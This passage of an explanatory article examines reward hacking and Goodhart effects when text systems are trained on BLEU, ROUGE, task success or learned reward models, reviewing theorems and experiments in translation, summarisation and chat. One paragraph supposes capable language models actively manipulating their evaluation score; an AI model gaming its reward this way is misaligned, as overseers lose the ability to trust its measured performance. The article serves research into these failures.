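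In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs beyond the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between score and quality. Among summaries of ordinary length, one that contains more of the reference's words probably covers more of the important points. A system trained on ROUGE recall with no length limit could score even higher by copying the whole article, which contains most of the reference's words, but the copy would not be a summary. We can't judge such an output from a correlation measured on ordinary summaries.

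Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a feature that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a learned score may rise with length, and training on that score then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Similarly, in the two-ingredient model, wording accompanied quality in earlier systems because meaning improved at the same time, but training mostly changes the wording.

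Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a story from colonial India, where the authorities supposedly paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Similarly, a translation company paid by BLEU score could obtain the references and submit lightly edited copies. A language model could also be the other party if it actively manipulated the score, though *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged the models in its own experiments too weak for that. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) conjectures that sufficiently capable systems will produce outputs that are harder for the evaluator to assess accurately. Better evaluation would then help less than it does against a system that merely neglects what isn't measured.

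### What the theorems prove

One might hope to avoid all this by designing a better proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when no increase in a proxy could ever reduce the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ (two versions of a system, for instance) such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

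where *J* is the average reward a policy earns. If there is no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*.

A proxy can be hackable even if it never ranks a worse text above a better one. Suppose a system can send one of three messages: one that fails to book a meeting (quality 0), a curt one that books it (quality 1), and a clear, polite one that books it (quality 2). The proxy reward is 1 for a booking and 0 for a failure. A system that sends the polite message 80% of the time and the failing one otherwise averages a reward of 0.8 and a quality of 1.6. A system that always sends the curt message averages 1 on both. Switching from the first system to the second therefore raises the average reward but lowers the average quality.

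Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the normal situation. Their main theorem covers any set of policies with some room to vary every probability slightly in every direction. On such a set, a proxy and a true reward that both distinguish between policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. This is because average reward is a weighted sum, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface in the space of possible behaviours. If the surfaces for the two rewards are not parallel, they cross, and near the crossing some change in behaviour always raises one reward and lowers the other.

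The theorem holds however the environment behaves, provided the number of situations and actions is finite and rewards depend only on the current situation and action. It still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action.

The result can be different when the list of possible policies is finite. If the booking system had to send the same message every time, there would be only three possible policies, and the pass/fail proxy would never prefer a worse one. Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies exist for all finite lists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later corrected the theorem by adding the condition that the policies must not all lie on one line. A language model is closer to the earlier case, where the policies don't form a finite list, because training adjusts the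 probabilities of its words continuously.

Under this very strict definition, one bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever go from the better policy to the worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that one can't tell from hackability whether the policy that training produces will be good or bad. Skalse and colleagues make the same point, and cite earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict failure in any particular case.

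Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, predict failure under stronger assumptions. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. More of any attribute is always better, and limited resources force trade-offs. The optimiser raises the proxy as far as possible. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because any remaining amount could be traded for something the proxy rewards.

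That need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their central theorem adds two conditions. First, any sufficiently extreme change must be impossible or undesirable, which holds, for example, when each attribute brings diminishing returns relative to the resources it uses. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's overall utility below any given level. Everything the proxy rewards here is good, and the damage comes entirely from what it omits, whereas the proxy in the BLEU model rewards something mildly harmful.

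Text meets these conditions only in part. A word limit forces trade-offs, since a sentence of explanation takes space from something else. But accuracy and grammar can improve together, and leaving punctuation out of a reward can do only limited damage. The theorem is more worrying when the reward omits an attribute such as truthfulness, where the worst case is very bad.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

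Both sets of results concern optimisation without a limit, but a flawed proxy can still help when optimisation is limited. Suppose in the BLEU model a little imitation of the reference is harmless but a lot is grating, so that quality is *m* − 0.2*w*² with *w* starting at zero. Let *ε* be the size of the change training may make, with *ε* = 1 as the original limit. BLEU training then changes quality by about 0.105*ε* − 0.18*ε*². Quality rises until *ε* is about 0.29, returns to its starting value at about 0.59, and then falls below it. BLEU rises the whole time, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Researchers have measured curves of this kind for learned metrics.

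*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) relates how strongly a proxy can safely be optimised to its correlation with the target. The researchers measure this correlation, *r*, on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reward training. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This happened in all four of their realistic test settings, including traffic control and training a language model on human feedback. They also proved that a penalty for moving away from the base policy can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

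For a system that chooses one output, the reasoning is short. Let *D* measure how far training has moved the output probabilities:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{base}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{base}}(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Measure proxy and quality in standard deviations, and split the proxy into *r* times quality plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with quality. A shift of size *D* can raise the average remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)D}$. Any gain in the proxy beyond that must come from quality, so

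$$\text{quality gain} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D}}{r}$$

When *D* is 0.25, the proxy gain can be at most 0.5. At that maximum, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.31, while a correlation of 0.32, as in the earlier example of single-sentence scores, guarantees only 0.08. The relevant correlation is across individual outputs of the model in training, where BLEU is weak, so its much better record at ranking whole systems doesn't help.

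The guarantee also disappears quickly as outputs become unusual. If training raises the probability of one output from one in a million to one in ten, that output alone adds about 10,000 to *D*, which makes the bound useless. Laidlaw and colleagues note that training on human feedback usually already includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, though it measures distance differently.

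A second reason a score can be safe to optimise is that it shares a causal path with the target, so only improving the text can raise it. Suppose that in the original BLEU model, wording could improve only together with meaning, and by the same amount. BLEU training would then raise both by 0.316 and quality by 0.253. Prentice's condition tests for such a path, because if a treatment works only through the surrogate, it explains no further difference in outcome once the surrogate is accounted for.

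Even without a shared path, a proxy can be safe if there is no easy way to raise the score without raising quality. In the original model, BLEU training lowers quality because the cost coefficient for meaning is 9. With any coefficient below 5, it would raise quality, even though BLEU would have the same flaw. This threshold is 1 divided by 0.2, the harm from a unit of imitation, so a more harmful shortcut can lower quality even if it is harder to take. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a very easy shortcut in legal reasoning. If a reward counts surface features of an answer and does not penalise evasion, the best strategy is to avoid committing to any conclusion.

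### Applying the test to task success

A task-success reward removes the particular shortcut in the BLEU model. Many wordings lead to the same booking and earn the same reward, so a system gains nothing by imitating one translator's phrases. If *m* stands for getting the task right, training on success corresponds to the second row of the table, where quality rises by 0.333, not far below the best possible 0.389. The reward and the target also have more causes in common, because the correct day in the message both gives the reader what they need and makes the program book Friday.

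Task success is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists programmatic verifiers among the sources of proxy rewards, along with human annotations and labels from other AI systems. The booking example shows how a pass/fail reward can favour a reliable curt message over a polite one that sometimes fails. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values, but their definition is strict, and they caution against drawing strong conclusions from it.

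How much an omission matters depends on whether the omitted quality competes with success. If politeness has no effect on success, a success reward gives no reason to remove or add it. If a short robotic message is slightly easier for the booking program to read, training will make such messages more common, and politeness will decline as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Skalse and colleagues draw a rough rule from the example of a cleaning robot whose reward counts only some of the rooms. Leaving out details is safe if together they matter less than any single thing the reward includes. A reward for correct sums may come close to meeting this rule, but a reward for getting a customer to end a complaint probably does not.

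A system can still take shortcuts wherever the checker accepts something easier than the task. For example, a system that guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions will be right about half the time without doing the reasoning the questions were meant to require.

Pass/fail rewards reduce the pressure to over-optimise because a request stops changing the model once every sampled response to it succeeds, since no reward then differs from the average. BLEU almost never reaches its maximum, and it gives different scores to equally good translations, so training on it keeps rewarding small matches in wording long after the meaning is right.

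## What happened when systems were trained on BLEU or ROUGE?

In 2003, a year after BLEU appeared, Franz Josef Och introduced minimum error rate training, which tuned translation systems to do well on a chosen metric, usually BLEU. The statistical systems of the time ranked candidate translations by a weighted sum of several scores, such as one for how natural the output sounded. Och's method searched for the weights that gave the best result on the metric. It did not change which phrases the system could use, so it had only a limited effect on the wording.

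Neural translation systems have millions of adjustable parameters, and reward training can change all of them. Ranzato and colleagues (2015) trained such systems with MIXER, which gradually switches from likelihood to a reward. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015) adapted another method from the older statistical systems. For each source sentence, minimum risk training samples about 100 candidate translations, adds the reference, and shifts probability towards the candidates with higher BLEU scores.

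Suppose three candidates score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an average score of 0.50, while one that gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 averages 0.83. The method rescales the candidates' probabilities to sum to 1, so it can raise one candidate's probability only by lowering that of others in the sample. Shen and colleagues reported significant improvements in BLEU over likelihood training for Chinese–English, English–French and English–German.

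### Google's translation system

Wu and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether such gains matter to readers. They trained an English–French model on likelihood for about six days on 96 GPUs, then refined it for about three more days with a reward based on GLEU, their substitute for BLEU on single sentences. Over eight runs, refinement raised the average BLEU score on the test set from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, the score rose by about 0.4 on the sentences used to monitor training but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test set, so even the metric did not reliably improve on new text.

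Human raters then scored four side-by-side English–French translations of each of 500 sentences. A score of 6 meant a perfect translation, 4 meant it kept most of the meaning but might contain grammar mistakes, and 0 meant nonsense. Both neural translations came from ensembles, each combining the predictions of eight models.

| Translation | BLEU | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
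| Neural system before refinement | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after refinement | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Refining the system on BLEU raised its BLEU score by 0.81 points, but the human score fell by 0.02. The experiment therefore found no detectable gain in human-rated quality, and the drop is too small to show that BLEU training did any harm.

Wu and colleagues gave three possible explanations. The sample of 500 sentences was fairly small, the BLEU gain may have been too small for raters to notice, and BLEU may not match quality as people perceive it.

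A rough calculation suggests that the sample was large enough to rule out a gain in human score of the size expected from the increase in BLEU, but not a smaller one. Suppose that the difference between the two neural systems' scores for a sentence has a standard deviation of 1. The average over 500 sentences then has a standard error of about 0.045, so the result is consistent with a true change anywhere between about −0.11 and +0.07. The step from the phrase-based system to the neural one had raised the human score by 0.59 points and BLEU by 3.35. At that rate, another 0.81 points of BLEU should have raised the human score by about 0.14, which is outside that range. The rate is uncertain, however, because BLEU treats different types of system differently.

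The second explanation is also plausible. In Mathur and colleagues' comparisons, raters often saw no difference in quality when one system's BLEU score was slightly higher than another's, and few of the higher-scoring systems can have gained their lead through reward training. A null result for a gain of 0.81 BLEU is therefore weak evidence of a problem specific to BLEU training.

The refined model probably learned some useful things that an adjusted search already provided. Wu and colleagues had changed the search for the best translation so that it stopped favouring short outputs and gave credit for covering the whole source sentence. On the sentences used for monitoring, refinement raised BLEU by 1.7 points with a basic search (from 30.3 to 32.0) but by only 0.8 with the adjusted one (from 31.4 to 32.2). Their explanation is that reward training had taught the model to cover the full source,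 because both omissions and additions lower the reward. A developer with a simpler search might have seen a real improvement from the same training.

Because of the human evaluation result, Wu and colleagues left refinement out of their experiments on Google's much larger production datasets. On those datasets, models trained only on likelihood closed 58% to 87% of the gap in human scores between the phrase-based system and human translators, depending on the language pair.

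Other researchers continued to train on BLEU. Wu, Tian and colleagues described the training as unstable in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018), but they combined it with extra single-language text to set a new record for Chinese–English translation. A survey, *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), concluded that reinforcement learning had produced some gains in isolated experiments but struggled to improve on stronger systems.

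### Summaries that scored higher and read worse

Summarisation provides clearer evidence of harm. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a network to summarise news articles in its own words. They compared likelihood training, training on ROUGE alone, and a mixed objective:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

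The reward part uses policy gradient, and its baseline is the ROUGE score of the summary the model produces when it always picks the most probable word. People also rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10. The table gives the results on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts.

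| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 2nd |
| ROUGE | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 3rd |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 1st |

Training on ROUGE alone gave the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the least readable summaries. Paulus and colleagues had expected something like this, so they added a likelihood term to the training objective, because a model of ordinary language captures readability better than word overlap does.

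The mixed objective raised ROUGE by less than the pure reward did, but people found its summaries more readable than those from likelihood training. Rewarding overlap with a reference can therefore improve a text if another part of the objective keeps the language normal. Google's refinement also included a likelihood term, which may be one reason it did no visible damage.

The paper's abstract reports a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and says that human evaluation found higher-quality summaries. The score came from the model trained on ROUGE alone, but the summaries that people rated highly came from the mixed model. A reader who saw only the abstract could easily conclude that the same model achieved both.

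*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) limits the problem in another way, by using reinforcement learning to train the system to select sentences from the article, which a separate component then rewrites. In a test on 100 articles, with three people judging each, this system beat an earlier summariser on relevance and readability. The two systems differed in design as well as training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. But it is consistent with word overlap being a safer guide to what a summary should include than to how it should read.

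### Did other metrics improve too?

Another way to test BLEU training is to score the outputs with metrics not used in training. Nakatani, Kajiwara and Ninomiya (2022) did this for German–English translation in *Comparing BERT-based Reward Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*. They started from one likelihood-trained model, refined it separately with each of eight metrics as the reward, and scored every resulting model with all eight. BLEU and chrF measure text overlap. The other six metrics use BERT or a closely related language model to compare meanings, and all six correlated better than BLEU with human ratings of single sentences.

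Training on BLEU raised BLEU from 33.73 to 34.26 and chrF from 54.27 to 54.39, but the other six scores fell. BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, had the largest relative drop, from 0.064 to 0.023. That drop was more than three times the gain from training on BLEURT itself.

One would expect this pattern if the model learned to match the references' wording but conveyed the meaning somewhat less accurately. The evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the outputs and the six metrics rely on similar language models, so they may share errors. Training on chrF, which also matches surface text, raised all eight scores, so surface matching in general was not the cause. The next section covers the problems with rewards from learned metrics.

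### Was the reward doing the work?

All of this assumes that the model was learning from the reward. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned that assumption in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. Training a German–English system on BLEU raised its score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

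A constant reward contains no information about quality, and its average effect on the parameters is zero, but individual updates can still change them. Suppose a model gives "Friday" a probability of 0.8 and "Monday" 0.2. When it samples "Friday", the update raises that word's internal score by an amount proportional to 0.2. When it samples "Monday", the update lowers the score of "Friday" by an amount proportional to 0.8. These changes cancel out on average, because 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8. But most contexts are sampled only a few times during training, and a single update has an 80% chance of making "Friday" more probable.

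Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, in which words that were already probable become more so. In their BLEU-trained system, entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, fell from 3.45 to 2.82. Earlier research had linked more concentrated distributions to better BLEU scores, so the effect could explain the gain even if the reward contributed nothing.

They also argued that policy gradient would rarely correct a real mistake, because it can reward only words that the model samples. In simulations with a realistic vocabulary, the correct word became the top choice within 100,000 steps only if it had started in second place. When the actual translation system's first choice was wrong, the correct word ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

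Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. In one, they refined a German–English model on the collection of talks it had already been trained on. In the other, they adapted a model trained on different data to the talks. The table shows the adapted model's BLEU scores on new sentences from the talks.

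| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| None after likelihood training | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus average reward | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training on BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Likelihood training on the talks | – | 29.38 |

The constant reward gave no notable gain in either setting, contrary to what Choshen and colleagues had found. The BLEU reward made little difference in the familiar domain but a large one in the new one, especially when training could lower the probability of poor outputs as well as raise that of good ones. The gains didn't correspond to changes in peakiness. For example, rescaling the rewards improved BLEU without making the distribution any peakier than plain policy gradient did.

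Kiegeland and Kreutzer showed that the choice of reward can matter, at least when the model has a lot left to learn. They suggest that small gains in familiar domains explain why a constant reward had once looked as good as BLEU. But their evidence consists entirely of BLEU scores, so it shows that the training can raise BLEU but not whether readers benefit.

If peakiness had caused Google's whole BLEU gain, the unchanged human ratings would be weak evidence about BLEU as a reward. Peakiness is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because Wu and colleagues subtracted the average reward from each reward, which would turn a constant reward into zero.

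### Human ratings of BLEU-trained translations

In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that reward training would work better if a translation system had fewer words to choose from at each step. They cut the vocabulary from 17,000–31,000 word pieces to 1,000 and trained systems to translate German, Czech, Russian and Turkish into English. The average gain from BLEU training rose from about 0.3 points to about 1.2. But the smaller vocabulary also made the starting models much worse, and even after reward training they scored below models with the full vocabulary.

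The second method kept the full vocabulary but took the numerical representations of the output words from BERT and froze them. Words with related meanings have similar representations in BERT, so what the model learns about one word can carry over to related words. After BLEU training, this system scored about 1.5 points higher on average than an ordinary BLEU-trained one. Two professional annotators rated 100 translations per language, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how well each conveyed the reference's information. They gave this system higher scores in all four languages, and the overall difference was statistically significant.

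This is a real gain in human ratings, but it can't be credited to BLEU training, which both systems had received. The BLEU scores suggest that much of the difference came from BERT's representations. With likelihood training alone, the model that used them was already about 0.8 BLEU points ahead of the ordinary BLEU-trained system, more than half of the final lead. The experiment shows that a higher BLEU score can still go with better human ratings after both systems have trained on BLEU, but not how raters would have judged either system before that training.

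### BLEU as a reward for chat models

The strongest case for BLEU as a reward comes from Chang and colleagues, who applied it to general chatbot requests. They first tested how well BLEU predicts which of two replies people prefer, using 889 comparisons from Chatbot Arena where the user clearly preferred one. Chatbot Arena doesn't supply reference replies, so they generated some with other language models.

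Users preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time when each request had five references. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences matched users' choices 76.7% of the time. Always choosing the longer reply matched them 65.1% of the time, so length appears to account for much of either method's agreement with users, but not all of it.

Word matching can pick out a better answer when the words a reply shares with the reference contain the facts and show that the reply followed the instructions. For example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The reply with the higher BLEU score had the same language headings and figure of 6.1 billion as the reference, while the other gave a wrong number. BLEU did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look very different.

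Chang and colleagues then trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and one of Meta's Llama 3.1 with BLEU as the reward. They assembled 50,000 requests with references. Humans wrote 45.2% of the references, and language models wrote the rest. They trained on the 5,000 requests where the starting model's BLEU score was lowest. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks, judged by another language model, GPT-4.1-mini.

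| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Likelihood, same number of steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

BLEU training improved all three models. Its results were close to those of reward-model training on the larger Qwen model, 2.4 points lower on the smaller one, and slightly higher on Llama. The random reward had little effect on one Qwen model and made the other worse, so the gains from BLEU were not a side effect of the training procedure.

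The last row makes the result less impressive. BLEU training ran for 1,250 steps, far more than a single pass of likelihood training over the same requests. When Chang and colleagues gave likelihood training the same number of steps, it beat the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and practically tied with it on Llama. They note that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, but anyone who has the references that BLEU training needs can also use them for likelihood training. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results, likelihood training on the new domain's references also did better, scoring 29.38 against 27.08 for the best BLEU-based method.

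Two annotators also compared 120 pairs of replies from the larger Qwen model, with one reply in each pair from a version trained on BLEU and the other from a version trained with the reward model. One annotator judged the BLEU version's reply at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so if the second annotator called more than 5% of the pairs ties, that annotator preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU version.

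The two annotators were co-authors of the paper, but they had not helped set up the test or seen any outputs before, and they did not know which system wrote each reply. In the 63 pairs where both had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The test supports the claim that BLEU training and reward-model training produced replies of roughly similar quality. It did not include replies from the starting model or from likelihood training, so people never judged whether BLEU training improved on either.

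An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained model higher than the model trained with a reward model on two sets of factual questions and about the same on a third. The larger BLEU-trained Qwen model began 27.1% of its replies with "Certainly!" and the smaller one 51.6%, although fewer than 1% of the references contain it. Chang and colleagues think that training amplified a tendency the models already had, since the word could hardly have raised their BLEU scores much. They removed such openers before the human test, so the annotators' ratings do not reflect them.

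### What was different from 2016?

The starting models had much more room to improve than Google's system, which had already learned from 36 million sentence pairs before refinement and was translating text of the same general kind. The starting Qwen model sometimes failed to address the request. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, it produced a programming exercise with some Korean in it. For a model that bad at following instructions, almost any change that brings its replies closer to a sensible reference also makes them more useful. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's large gains in an unfamiliar domain fit the same explanation.

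The modern models had also absorbed a great deal of knowledge from their original training. A reward could bring out abilities they already had, which avoids the problem that policy gradient cannot reward words the model never samples. Chang and colleagues first gave Llama some likelihood training because without it the model could barely handle chat requests.

The choice of training requests made a large difference. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 requests, the larger Qwen model started at 34.3. It rose to 45.3 when trained on the requests with the lowest initial BLEU scores and to 40.7 with a random selection, but fell to 33.4 with the highest-scoring requests. Much as in Google's experiment, further BLEU training brought no benefit where replies already resembled the references.

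Good references helped too, but strong models did not always produce them. In the same small experiment, the original mixture of human and machine references gave the best result, 45.3. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 42.4, and those from the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B gave 41.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro's references gave only 34.6, hardly any improvement, even though BLEU had agreed with human choices 69.5% of the time when using them. The result may have been low partly because Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the model being trained could write at most 512. Across the reference models, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with human choices and the training results was only 0.34.

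Training was also shorter in the main experiments, which made one pass through 5,000 requests in 1,250 steps, whereas Google's refinement ran for about 400,000 steps. If BLEU training first improves replies and later distorts them, as the theory allows, a short run could improve them and end before the distortion begins. Chang and colleagues list training time among the factors they did not fully explore, and their experiments do not separate its effect from that of stronger starting models.

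## Does a metric learned from human ratings close the gap?

A learned metric is a neural network trained to predict the ratings people gave to earlier texts. Unlike BLEU, it can credit a good paraphrase, because it compares meanings and has learned from the ratings which differences matter to people. From about 2020, researchers hoped such metrics would work as rewards where BLEU had failed.

### How ratings become a score

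A typical training set contains source sentences $x_i$, machine translations $y_i$, references $z_i$ and human ratings $h_i$. The developers adjust the network's parameters φ to make its predictions as close to the ratings as possible:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \big(f_\phi(x_i, y_i, z_i) - h_i\big)^2$$

The network usually starts from a language model that already represents "moved" and "rescheduled" as similar. BLEURT compares the translation only with the reference. Its developers trained it first on artificial data to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then on human ratings from WMT. COMET also uses the source sentence. MetricX, from Google, predicts MQM penalties, so its scores run from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for a very bad one. Researchers negate the score when they use it as a reward.

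Quality estimation leaves out the reference and predicts the rating from the source and the translation alone. CometKiwi works this way, while MetricX-24 and xCOMET can work with or without a reference. Quality estimation can score a translation of any sentence, including the vast majority that no person has translated, and it can't penalise a system for differing from one translator's wording. But without a reference, it has less evidence of what a correct translation looks like.

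### Training on BLEURT

In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) tested whether BLEURT made a better reward than BLEU. They started with translation systems trained to maximize likelihood, covering four language pairs. Each system produced ten candidate translations per source sentence, and training raised the probability of the highest-reward candidate relative to the lowest-reward one. The table shows the effect of training on BLEURT.

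| Translation into English from | BLEURT, before → after | BLEU, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 → 0.195 | 30.21 → 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 → 0.077 | 34.11 → 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 → 0.155 | 34.20 → 33.07 |
| Japanese | 0.154 → 0.202 | 28.81 → 20.75 |

For Japanese, crowd workers who compared the new translations with the old ones found little overall difference in quality, even though BLEU had dropped by eight points, which would normally suggest a much worse system. They preferred the new version for coverage (how much of the content survives) in 22% of cases and the old one in 20%. For adequacy, the figures were 26% and 29%. The new translations differed from the old by about 12 words per sentence, in sentences that averaged 26 words, so training had reworded nearly half the text.

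Across German, Russian and Japanese together, the BLEURT-trained systems won on coverage by 23% to 17%. They led on adequacy by only 24% to 22% and tied on fluency. Shu and colleagues call the coverage result a clear sign of improvement, but it rests on at most 150 sentences, with roughly 35 wins and 26 losses. If a coin toss had decided each of those roughly 61 wins and losses, a gap at least that large would appear about three times in ten.

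In the same experiment, systems trained on a smoothed version of BLEU also beat the original systems, by 26% to 16% on adequacy and 22% to 16% on coverage. That is at least as good as the BLEURT-trained systems did against the originals, but in direct comparisons the BLEURT-trained systems were slightly ahead on both measures. These results don't fully agree, and the samples are too small to show which reward was better. They do show that BLEU can fall a lot without a large fall in quality.

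Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations where the metrics strongly disagreed, with BLEURT up and BLEU down. They judged 25 better than the original, 10 similar and 5 worse. But they noticed that BLEURT could change sharply when one wrong surname replaced another, which should make little difference. Yan and colleagues later found a much worse fault when they used minimum risk training to search for weaknesses in metrics. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), they reported sentences that BLEURT scored highly regardless of the reference.

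### Optimising a model of human preferences

Summarisation provides a cleaner comparison between word overlap and a learned reward. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI showed people two summaries of a Reddit post and asked which was better. They then trained a reward model *r* to give the preferred summary the higher score, by minimising

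$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{preferred}}) - r(x, y_{\text{other}})\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If the first summary scores 1 point higher than the second, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 73%. Having raters compare two summaries avoids the problem that one rater may give a summary 4 out of 5 where another would give it 3.

A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained with reinforcement learning on this reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. People preferred its summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times as large, which had only learned from examples, 43% of the time.

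Stiennon and colleagues compared the reward model with ROUGE by generating many summaries of each post and keeping the one with the highest score under each measure. As the number of candidates grew, choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a much lower level of quality, than choosing by the reward model. ROUGE also agreed with people's choices less often as the summaries improved. The agreement rate was about 57% for summaries from models trained on examples and about 50%, no better than chance, for summaries from models trained on human feedback.

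Optimizing the learned reward too far also made summaries worse. When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, predicted preference kept rising, but actual human preference peaked and then fell.

Measuring such a curve with people is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with another model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A large "gold" reward model supplied the preferences, smaller proxy reward models learned from its choices, and the researchers optimised the proxies while tracking the gold score. They measured how far optimisation had moved the system by

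$$d = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{new}}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{start}}(y)}\right]}$$

and found that two simple formulas fitted the change in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best of }n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first formula is for keeping the best of *n* outputs and the second is for reinforcement learning, each with its own α and β. Roughly, α describes how much the proxy helps at first and β how quickly its errors offset that gain. The first curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

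For the best of *n*, the quantity under the square root is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. If α is 1 and β is 0.3, choosing from 4 candidates raises the gold score by 0.61, and choosing from 43 raises it by 0.83. Choosing from 1,000 raises it by only 0.66, although the proxy score keeps rising as *n* grows.

Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, led to higher gold scores, but the scores still eventually fell with further optimization. In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early. The gold model was a neural network similar to the proxies, so the experiment could not measure the part of the gap that comes from things people may care about but neither kind of model represents.

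### Choosing outputs with a metric

A developer can also use a metric without any reward training, by having the system produce several translations and letting the metric choose one. This is called reranking. With quality estimation, the developer simply keeps the candidate with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead uses a metric that needs references, and treats the other candidates as the references:

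$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} \text{metric}(y, y')$$

If most of the candidates *C* say in different words that the meeting is on Friday and one says Monday, the Monday candidate should score poorly. MBR fails when the system makes the same mistake in most of its candidates.

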